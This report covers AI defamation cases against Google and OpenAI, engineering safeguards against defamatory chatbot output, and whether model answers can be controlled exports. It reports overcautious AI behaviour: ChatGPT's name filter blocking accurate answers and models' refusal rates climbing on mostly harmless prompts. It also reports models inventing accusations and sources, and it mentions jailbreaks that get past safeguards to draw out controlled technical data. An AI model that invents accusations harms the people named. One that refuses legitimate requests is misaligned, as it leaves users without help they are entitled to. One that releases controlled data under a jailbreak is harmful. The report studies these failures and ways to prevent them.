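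The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Nine contained accusations of sexual misconduct, and four linked Starbuck to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Others included an invented criminal record, a shooting and a nonexistent ex-wife. Starbuck alleges that the AI also fabricated its sources. Google didn't contend that any of the outputs was true. It argued that he had failed to allege publication, actual malice or damages.

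To show publication, Starbuck pointed to two unnamed people who had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also cited a figure generated by the AI itself, that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was relying on an AI he called unreliable. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible that the system tracked its users.

That reading was generous, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to usage records, and a system that invents criminal convictions can also invent a number. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can request them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

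Starbuck's evidence of actual malice has a similar weakness. He alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Before any discovery, Adams declined to rule out that the AI could "review and understand its own programming" (Claims Journal, 2026). But language models can produce fluent explanations of their own behaviour even when those explanations are wrong, so this allegation will need support from documents or witnesses.

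The two letters are more promising because both predate every output in the lawsuit. The court hadn't seen them, but Adams reasoned that they might have described the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI's outputs, who might then have been able to act but did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that those people acted with actual malice, because showing that the company as a whole received a letter isn't enough.

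The dates will matter too. The first outputs came two days after the second letter, which is little time for even a diligent company to act. The last came more than two months after that letter, which looks worse for Google. But that output was the story about the shooting, and Google would not have learned from a letter about other accusations that this one was false.

Google also relied on its disclaimers, as OpenAI had. Adams wouldn't consider them yet because the court couldn't tell what they said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Starbuck's alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough to show damages for the case to continue.

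Discovery therefore has to establish who received the outputs, which warnings they saw, what the letters contained and who at Google read them. Whether an AI output can be defamatory at all also remains open, because Google assumed for this motion only that it can. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but later lost, so Starbuck's success at this stage is a poor guide to the result.

### The Munich ruling

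In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to other companies' subscription traps. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and that page didn't mention the publisher.

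On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted the publisher and a subsidiary most of what they asked for (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Its interim injunction forbids Google to repeat the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because the court held Google directly responsible for the summaries as its own statements.

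PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for denying Google that privilege. The AI had written the summaries in its own words, and they contained accusations that appeared in none of the sources. Treating the summaries like search results would also have left the publishers without a remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites over accusations those sites had never published.

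German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. They reason that a search engine can't check the whole web and that people need one to use the internet. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) found that neither reason applies to Google's AI Overviews. Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it, and people can still search without the summary. For the same reason, the court denied Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives companies that host other people's content.

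The court didn't have to find Google at fault, because German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop. A claim for damages would generally require it, so the ruling doesn't mean Google must pay for every hallucination. The burden of proof also helped the publishers. Google had to show that the damaging factual statements were probably true, and unverified customer reviews weren't enough. In American cases about public issues, the plaintiff usually has to prove that a statement is false.

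Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and could have followed the links to check. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can make the newspaper liable even if the article corrects it. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to open every link before relying on it. These summaries contained no warning that they might be unreliable, so it is less clear how the court would treat summaries with a prominent warning.

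The publishers' lawyers had written to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. The court considered whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after notice, but didn't need to decide because the publishers had given notice twice.

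By the time of the ruling, the original text had disappeared, and a newer summary warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the outputs vary and Google had not given a binding promise with a penalty attached. This reasoning would apply to any language model, since a model can generate the same accusation in new words after the original text is gone.

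Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to the Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. By late October, Forrester had counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Individuals in the EU can also challenge false statements under data protection law, but the publishers couldn't because they are companies.

The table compares the three rulings.

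| | Walters | Starbuck | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment, after discovery | Motion to dismiss, before discovery | Interim injunction, after a hearing |
| Disclaimers | Helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault | Not considered yet | No warning in the summaries; links to sources were no defence |
| Publication | One reader, who didn't believe the answer | Inferred from two readers and the AI's own figure | Enough to show that a search had displayed the text |
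| Notice | None before the output, and no retraction request | Posts on X, then two letters to the legal department | A lawyers' letter and an online form |
| Fault | No negligence or actual malice | Actual malice is conceivable | Not required |

Google lost both of its cases after receiving complaints, while OpenAI won a case in which nobody had complained beforehand. Three cases under different laws and at different stages can't prove that notice decided the outcomes, but both Adams and the Munich court gave it weight.

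### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Notice matters much less for ordinary websites in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". Courts have held since the 1990s that a forum is therefore not liable for a user's lie, even after the victim complains. If the law also covered chatbots this way, a provider could ignore letters like Starbuck's without becoming liable.

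Section 230 shields online services in the US from liability for information provided by someone else. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that it doesn't protect AI companies from liability for what their models compose. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new accusation is at least partly responsible for creating it, so the accusation doesn't come only from someone else.

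Defenders of broader protection reply that a model, like a search engine, works from text other people wrote and responds to a user's prompt. They can cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search excerpt had placed a man's name directly after words from an unrelated case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google.

But every word of that excerpt came from someone else's page. Volokh's reading is much more persuasive in Keene's case, which alleges that Google's AI attributed to Wikipedia a statement that Wikipedia never contained. His reading is weaker when a chatbot accurately quotes another person's false accusation, or when a user dictates a lie and asks for better grammar. Neither American ruling settles the question, because OpenAI won on other grounds and Google didn't raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck.

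### Can notice followed by inaction prove fault?

Volokh accepts that knowing a model sometimes errs isn't actual malice, since the test concerns the particular statement. In his view, that changes once someone tells the company about a specific falsehood. If the company does nothing and the model keeps producing it, the company is knowingly spreading a falsehood, or is at least reckless, so even a public figure could win.

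OpenAI took a narrower view of knowledge in *Walters*. It argued that nobody at the company was aware of the output before Riehl saw it, AEI reports. A New York University legal clinic disagrees in the Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* The clinic warns that requiring real-time knowledge would leave people without a remedy even when a company knows its AI keeps repeating the same accusation. But it also rejects Walters's theory that general awareness of hallucinations is negligence, because companies could then hardly release generative AI at all. Volokh's rule avoids both problems by making a provider responsible for an accusation once it has reason to know about that specific accusation.

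Much would depend on what the notice contains. American courts have long recognised that people deny true accusations as well as false ones, so a bare denial is weak evidence that a publisher knew the accusation was false. A notice is much stronger if it quotes the output and shows that the article cited as its source doesn't exist. The provider can check that in minutes, and a company that doesn't check looks reckless.

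Rewording shouldn't matter much, because the provider learns from a notice that the accusation itself is false. The provider doesn't learn that about a new accusation, such as the story about the shooting. In *Walters*, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted against actual malice, so a provider that blocks an accusation but misses some paraphrases should have a much better defence than one that ignores the notice.

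Keene's case may test this in federal court, where a complaint must be plausible, not just conceivable. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint the next month, Keene alleged that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. Bot Mutiny notes that Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint and that none of the allegations had been proved.

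A private plaintiff with measurable losses would be a better test of negligence. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says this was false and that it lost customers as a result. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to be sent back. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company could win damages for its losses without proving what anyone at Google knew. But it would still have to show what reasonable care required, which Walters never did.

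### What would liability do to useful answers?

A notice rule also gives people a way to suppress the truth. A politician who was convicted of a crime can send the same letter as someone falsely described as convicted, and the provider needs time to check whether a complaint is valid. If wrongly keeping an answer could cost the provider millions and wrongly blocking it costs almost nothing, the provider will tend to block. US courts adopted the actual malice standard partly to prevent this kind of self-censorship by publishers.

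Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become more cautious after the Munich ruling and stop naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. A small firm that is left out could also lose customers. The Munich court was not persuaded by a similar argument from Google, which asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence.

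The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. It reasoned that the opinions in the summaries came from an algorithm rather than from any person's convictions, and that offering the summaries was mainly a business activity. An American court might give more weight to users' interest in receiving information. But the First Amendment lets a public figure recover damages for a false statement of fact published with actual malice. A narrow duty to act on well-documented notices would therefore be easier to defend than a general duty to prevent errors.

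Above the Law objected, in writing about *Walters*, that anyone could manufacture a lawsuit by asking a chatbot to fabricate a story and then suing over it. The elements of defamation already address much of this problem. If a person prompts for a story about himself and reads it alone, there is no publication, and a friend who helps him would know the story was invented.

Overblocking has already happened. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to output certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from giving accurate answers about Turley or anyone else with the same name.

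## Which safeguards reduce defamatory output?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search about money missing from a town library. The chatbot answers, "Dana Reed, the library's treasurer, was convicted of embezzling $40,000," and links to an article in the local newspaper. The link works, but according to the article, Reed discovered the theft and the police charged a bookkeeper.

Reed and the library are fictional, but ChatGPT made much the same mistake about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT falsely said that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower.

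### Blocking a name

Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, and the company eventually added a filter on his name. In late 2024, ChatGPT was refusing to output his name and others. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists six people whose names made ChatGPT stop: Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. An Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a hard-coded filter that halts the model's output before it reaches the user. In 404 Media's tests, typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt caused an error, even in the middle of a conversation.

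A name filter takes little compute because it only searches each answer for a short list of strings. ChatGPT's filter was also hard to evade. TechSpot reports that asking ChatGPT to print a name backwards did not get around it. But the filter covered only the consumer apps. Willison (2024) notes that it did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products, so those products could still have repeated the accusations.

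Binns and Edwards' *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) points out that name filters block both too little and too much. A filter on "Brian Hood" would miss an answer about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", which identifies him just as well. It would also block a namesake who wanted help with a CV. Students could not ask ChatGPT about the work of Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has written extensively about AI, because his name was filtered. Someone might also have been able to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page just by putting one of the filtered names on it.

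By the time TechSpot wrote, David Mayer's name no longer caused errors, but the other five names still did. If Reed complained and OpenAI blocked her name, ChatGPT would stop calling her an embezzler, but it would also be unable to tell anyone that she had uncovered the theft.

### Blocking the accusation after a notice

A more precise filter would block the accusation but still allow Reed's name. When her notice arrives, the provider would record who she is, what the model wrongly stated and what evidence disproves it. Whenever a later answer mentions her, a second model would compare each sentence with that record, and the system would remove or rewrite any sentence that repeats the accusation.

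The table shows why the comparison has to depend on meaning.

| Later output | Shares wording with the accusation? | Should the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | Yes |
| "Reed went to prison for stealing from the library." | Hardly | Yes |
| "Dana Reed was never convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | No, it is a correction |
| "Dana Reed, a Denver nurse, was convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | No, if it is true of the nurse |

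A filter that measures similarity of meaning, as retrieval does, would probably catch the prison version but might also block the correction, because two sentences on the same subject often get similar scores even when one denies the other. The second model therefore has to judge entailment, that is, whether a reader who accepts the output must also accept the accusation. It also needs details such as Reed's town and occupation so that it doesn't block statements about the nurse.

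A provider can store notices such as "Do not state that Dana Reed was convicted" and look up only those about people who appear in the conversation. If the system prompt instead contained 10,000 such notices of 50 tokens each, the model would have to process half a million tokens before every conversation. Users who got the chatbot to reveal its instructions could also see the full list of accusations.

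Changing the model itself is less dependable. Unlearning can leave the information recoverable, and fact editing, which adjusts a model's weights to replace one stored fact, may not change its answers to related questions. An edited model might answer correctly about Reed but still give her name when someone asks which library treasurer went to prison. Editing would also achieve little in Reed's case because the model misread an article that it will retrieve again.

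Providers don't appear to have published detection rates for this kind of block. A provider could measure its own by writing several hundred paraphrases, translations and indirect questions for each notice, along with a similar number of lawful sentences about the same person. Suppose 1,000 users a month ask about Reed, and the model would repeat the accusation to 100 of them. A block that catches 98% of those answers would still let two through. Binns and Edwards also doubt that a provider can stop the offending words permanently. This is a problem for a company under a German injunction that carries a fine for each violation, though in an American case about fault the 98 blocked answers should help the company's defense.

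Most of the expense comes from handling the notices, because someone has to check whether Reed's evidence is genuine. The law firm Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) advises people who sue to focus on repeated false outputs, earlier notice and a failure to correct, so providers have good reason to pay for that work. But the block does nothing until someone complains, and Reed may not find out about the answer until an employer has read it.

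### Training a model to admit uncertainty

Models guess partly because their training rewards it. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

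*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for an answer is positive only when *p*, the probability that it is correct, is greater than the threshold *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 points at 90% and 99 points at 99%. A provider could train its model with a high threshold for accusations of crime and a lower one for the heights of mountains.

In an example from the same paper, three popular language models each gave the wrong title and the wrong year for the dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist and one of its co-authors. Nobody is likely to sue over a dissertation title, but a model that fills gaps in a person's biography this way can also invent a lawsuit involving that person.

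Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of how often models guess. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no web search and are under instructions to answer only if they are confident. With *i* incorrect answers, *p* partly correct ones and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is

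*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

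Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combining each score with the model's hallucination rate gives the approximate share of all questions in each category.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
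| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Carbon gave less than a third as many wrong answers as Opus 5.5. But it also gave somewhat fewer correct answers, and about twice as many of its answers were incomplete or missing.

Hallucination rates can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But such figures depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. In court, a provider could honestly cite 2% and its opponent 51% for the same model.

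AA-Omniscience doesn't measure accusations against people. A typical question is about the heating value of coal coke, and a model that declines to guess that value may still falsely accuse someone of a crime. The test also doesn't allow web search, which many chatbots now use.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model developed in Switzerland, describes tests the developers ran before release. They tried to make the model accept a nonexistent lawsuit against a real person and write biographies of private individuals. The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the developers included as a language with little training data. It refused to write most of the biographies, and those it did write had disclaimers or didn't point to a recognisable person. The report gives no counts, so the tests don't provide a detection rate, but the Serbian result suggests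 that testing only in English would miss some failures.

A model that declines to answer a question can still say something false. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and inspected 64 answers in which the model had declined. Eleven of them, or 17%, still included something false about a related subject. A chatbot that replies "I have no record of a Dana Reed, but a Diane Reed was convicted of fraud" may have defamed Diane Reed, even though it declined to answer about Dana.

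Models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench*'s (2026) tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined to answer about half the questions. The paper recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells users where to find reliable information. During later training, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of prompts that look harmful but are mostly harmless. Some of those prompts deserved a refusal, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. The training also had many aims besides preventing defamation.

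Abstention might not have protected Reed at all. The model had the article and misread it, so it may have been quite confident.

### Checking the answer against its source

A system that retrieves documents can also use them to check its answer. The simplest check is whether a cited page exists. When ChatGPT falsely accused Turley of sexual harassment, it cited a Washington Post article that the newspaper never published. A program that looked up the article could have caught the false citation. Benesch notes that the outputs in recent lawsuits typically had no traceable source or cited an invented one.

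The answer about Reed passes that test and would also pass a keyword search, because the article contains her name, the word "embezzling" and the sum of $40,000. To catch the error, a second model has to compare the sentence with the article and classify the sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. Since the article names someone else as the suspect, the system should remove the accusation or replace it with a sentence based on the article: "Dana Reed discovered the theft, and police charged a bookkeeper."

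Without such a check, retrieval leaves many errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that answered from retrieved cases and statutes, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that did not support it, which is the error in Reed's case. Some questions asked about the career of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, so anything a tool attributed to him was false.

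More recent studies found the same problem outside law. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may cite more accurately.

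The medical study also tested the safeguard itself, by using a language model to check citations. The model agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is good enough to remove many false statements, but if the same rate held for accusations, about one judgement in eight would be wrong.

The check takes less computation than a patent search because the relevant document is already at hand. A 1,000-word newspaper article is roughly 1,300 tokens, so checking an answer against five articles takes about 6,500 tokens plus the answer. Delay may be a bigger problem. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, so the user could read that Reed is a criminal before the check finishes. The provider can avoid this by holding back sentences that accuse someone until the check finishes and showing the rest immediately.

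Researchers have built classifiers that could select the sentences that need a fact-check. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for recognising defamatory offences under German criminal law. The system checks whether a statement has an identifiable target, whether it disparages that target, and whether it is mainly a factual assertion or a value judgement. A model can often determine this from the text alone. Truth needs a separate check, but only for the small share of sentences that make a damaging factual statement about someone.

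Even a perfect source check can miss a false statement, because the source may be wrong. If the newspaper itself had confused Reed with the bookkeeper, the chatbot's sentence would match the article and pass. A report of a conviction may also be misleading if an appeals court has since overturned the conviction.

### Verifying each statement separately

A sentence can be mostly true and still defamatory, so some systems split answers into the smallest statements they can check. The answer about Reed contains at least four:

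1. Dana Reed was the library's treasurer.
2. Someone embezzled money from the library.
3. The sum was $40,000.
4. A court convicted Reed of taking it.

The article supports the first three claims but not the one about the conviction. A checker that gave the whole sentence a single score might accept the sentence, while checking each claim separately would reveal the unsupported one. The system can then search other sources, such as court records and other newspapers, which could also reveal an error in the cited article.

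*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) is the best-known version of this method. It split AI-written biographies of real people into short facts and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. Accuracy was lower for less famous people. That is worrying for defamation, because private individuals have less written about them than public figures and need to prove less in court.

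*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that verifies facts using Google searches instead of Wikipedia. The system rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself, sends several search queries and checks whether the results support it. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the system right in 76.

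The method cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters. At that price, a provider that serves 10 million answers a day would spend $1.9 million a day to check them all. Checking only the 1% that accuse a named person would cost $19,000 a day. Cheaper models have probably reduced both daily costs since then, but the searches still take time.

Splitting an answer into separate statements can remove the details that show whom each statement is about. If a checker had tested the summary in *Keene* by searching for "he is serving life without parole", it could have found reliable pages about Larry Hall and confirmed the statement, even though the answer was about James Keene. Each statement therefore has to include enough detail to identify the person, and the checker has to match that detail as well as the crime.

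True statements can also combine into a false accusation. Suppose the chatbot had written, "In March, $40,000 disappeared from the library. Reed, the treasurer, resigned a week later." Both sentences could be accurate, yet many readers would conclude that she took the money. Courts in many American states allow people to sue over such implications. To catch this one, the checker would have to check each statement and then assess what a reader would infer about Reed from the complete answer.

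A failed search doesn't prove that a statement is false, since many court records are not online and some are sealed. The provider therefore needs a default for when it finds no evidence either way. It could reasonably let an answer about a restaurant's opening hours through with a warning. But someone accused of a crime can lose their job, so the better default for an accusation is to withhold it until the system finds support.

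The table shows how each safeguard would probably handle the answer about Reed.

| Safeguard | Before Reed complains | After she complains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Misses it | Catches it if the answer names her | Blocks all other answers about her and her namesakes |
| Block on the accusation | Misses it | Catches most versions | Someone must check each notice |
| Abstention | Probably misses it, because the model misread a source | The same | Fewer useful answers |
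| Source check | Catches it if the checker reads the article correctly | The same | Extra computation and a short delay |
| Statement-by-statement verification | Catches it if the checker isolates the conviction | The same | More computation, searches and a longer delay |

A provider can combine these safeguards, using the source check to catch a false accusation when it first appears and a block on that specific accusation to keep it from recurring. Statement-by-statement verification is worth the extra money for answers that make serious accusations, especially against private people. A name block is hard to justify except as an emergency measure for a few days while the provider builds a narrower safeguard.

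### Do these filters suppress true accusations?

People need to be able to learn that a politician took bribes or that a doctor harmed patients. Chatbots probably give accurate answers of this kind much more often than they invent accusations. If nine in ten accusations in a chatbot's answers are true, a checker that correctly classifies 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones will block as many true accusations as false ones.

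Blocking names may benefit powerful people most. Techdirt's headline describes ChatGPT's name blocks as a way to avoid "nuisance threats", and such threats are easier to make with a lawyer. When a provider blocks a name to avoid a dispute, the person named doesn't have to show that the model wrote anything false.

Filters can also block people who are trying to repair the damage. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for filters that apply written policies, includes a request to draft a retraction after a neighbourhood newsletter named the wrong burglary suspect. A retraction usually has to mention the accusation to withdraw it, so a filter triggered by a name alongside a crime would block it. In another scenario, a teenager wants help with a video accusing a coach of selling steroids. The accusation might be malicious, or true and important to the other athletes' safety.

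Much of this objection does not apply to a source check, which tests whether an accusation has support rather than how damaging it is. An answer that accurately describes a politician's conviction and links to the court's judgment should pass. So should the retraction, if the checker correctly classifies it as a denial of the accusation. When a checker finds a problem, it can often correct the sentence instead of deleting it, as in Reed's case, so the user learns more than the original answer contained.

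But a test that relies on published sources can unfairly exclude true accusations. In a country where officials jail reporters, a true accusation of corruption may have no published source. Victims of abuse have often spoken privately for years before a newspaper printed their accounts. A chatbot that repeated only what established publications had reported would be of little use to someone trying to bring a new accusation to light.

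Safeguards can distinguish accusations that the model introduces from those that the user supplies. For example, if a teenager already believes that a coach sells steroids, the model reveals nothing new by helping to organise the evidence. It could help write a report to the school or the police that separates what the teenager saw from what other people said, without presenting the accusation as established fact. Similarly, a journalist could upload bank records and have the safeguard treat them as sources. A malicious user could still supply a lie and ask for polished prose, but that user has to decide to publish the result and may be liable for doing so.

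Blocks that follow a notice need a different protection because the complainant has an interest in the result. The provider can require evidence that the accusation is false and limit the block to that accusation. It should also reopen the case when new information appears. If a court later convicted Reed, for example, the correction would become a false denial if the block were permanent. Each entry should therefore have a review date, and the source check should be able to flag a new court record that conflicts with the entry.

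## When is a model's answer a controlled export?

Although truth is usually a defence to defamation, a company that sends controlled technical information to a foreign person without a required licence breaks US export rules even if the information is accurate.

Officials wrote these export rules for manufacturers, engineers and universities. In December 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a research group, argued that the rules also cover what a language model writes. Six months later the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but that order restricted who could use the models, regardless of what their answers contained.

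### What the two sets of rules cover

The State Department's arms rules (ITAR) apply to items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles, warships and military electronics. eCFR's *Technical data*, the official definition, covers information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify one of those items, including drawings, photographs and instructions. It excludes engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and general descriptions of a system. A model can therefore explain to anyone how radar works, but not necessarily how to manufacture a particular naval radar.

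The ITAR also regulate "defense services". According to the text in Lexaris, a legal database, these include helping a foreign person design, produce, repair or use a military item.

The Commerce Department's rules (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. They control "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an item covered by the EAR doesn't necessarily need a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The ITAR are stricter. Lawfare notes that they require government authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person, with narrow exemptions.

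Both sets of rules cover information sent out of the country and information released to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Information can be released in writing, in conversation, or by letting someone look at equipment that reveals how it works. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card can receive the same information as a citizen.

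Under the EAR, a deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, but the ITAR counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Under the ITAR, a release to someone who gave up Chinese citizenship 20 years ago is therefore still an export to China.

### Information that is already public

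Both sets of rules exempt public information, but they define it differently. Under the EAR, technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, such as on an open website. The EAR also exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Some things stay controlled even after publication, including certain encryption software and computer files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use to make a gun.

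The ITAR instead list the routes by which information can enter the "public domain", including bookshops, public libraries, open conferences in the United States and fundamental research at American universities. Posting something on a website is not on the list. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that anyone who is free to share EAR information can make it public, while ITAR information becomes public only through a listed route or with the State Department's authorisation.

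Patents are public under both sets of rules, so a model can usually explain a published patent to a user in any country, even if the invention has military uses.

### The argument that an answer can be an export

The Law Reform Institute set out its case in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. It depends on six premises:

1. The rules define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it.
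2. Publicly available models can write such information.
3. Sending it to a foreign person is an export.
4. The company that runs the model is the exporter.
5. The exemptions for public information don't cover every answer.
6. A company can be liable for a civil violation without intending one.

If all six are true, some providers may already be exporting without the licences they need.

The definitions support the premise about content, since neither mentions who or what produced the information. The institute adds that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window. The definitions may not cover inaccurate information, however. The ITAR cover information "required" for a military item, and the EAR cover what is "necessary" for a controlled one. A provider could argue that a wrong design isn't controlled, because nobody needs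 a hallucinated measurement to build the item. That argument would offer little protection for an answer with nine correct steps and one wrong one, because the correct steps could still be controlled.

Sending the text also fits the existing rules fairly well. A chatbot's reply to a user abroad is a transmission out of the United States, and a reply to a foreign user in Chicago resembles a written exchange. Arguing that an exchange requires a person on both sides would be unlikely to protect a company that set up an automatic email reply containing missile drawings, so it probably would not protect a chatbot provider either.

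### What the institute tested

To test whether models can produce controlled information, the institute worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items belong on the Munitions List. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers didn't use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

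The test shows that a model can produce controlled information, but not how often. The institute describes it as a proof of concept and gives no rate, so a model that produced controlled information once in a thousand attempts would count the same as one that did so every time. The institute is also withholding the categories it tested, to avoid helping anyone get around the rules, so other researchers cannot repeat the work. Nobody built the items to see whether the instructions worked.

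Another weakness is that the classifications were an expert's judgement, not a government decision. To call an answer technical data, the expert also had to conclude that the information was not in the public domain. Just Security doesn't explain how the testers established that, which is hard to do for a model trained on much of the web. However, the tested models are now at least a year old and newer ones are better at engineering, so the finding that models can produce such information is probably more likely to hold now.

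### Is the provider the exporter?

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item. The ITAR don't define the term. The institute reasons that a foreign user can't be the exporter, because that user is the recipient. The provider is the best candidate, at least when one company both develops and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install.

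This is persuasive for a consumer chatbot but less so when another business stands between the provider and the user. Suppose an American aerospace company builds a design assistant on a provider's model and gives accounts to its engineers in Brazil. The aerospace company chose the users and knows what they are working on, while the provider may see only requests from one corporate customer. Either company could be the exporter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly warns businesses that deemed exports may occur if foreign employees or contractors can reach a restricted model through an internal tool, even without logging in to the model directly.

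A foreign user who tricks a chatbot into revealing a controlled process could also break the export rules, because BIS requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person". The provider could still be liable, because civil liability for export violations is strict. Officials might reduce the provider's penalty or decide not to bring a case because of the jailbreak, and criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

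AI companies also face this problem internally. Foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the US AI workforce, and employees often use models before the company has added all the safeguards of the public version. If one of those models gives a foreign researcher controlled technical information, the company may have made a deemed export even if the information never leaves the building. Universities and defence contractors already manage such risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, logging and restricted access.

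### What if a model only recombines public facts?

Models learn largely from public text, so a provider can argue that a model's answers contain nothing new. The institute replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, or go beyond those facts.

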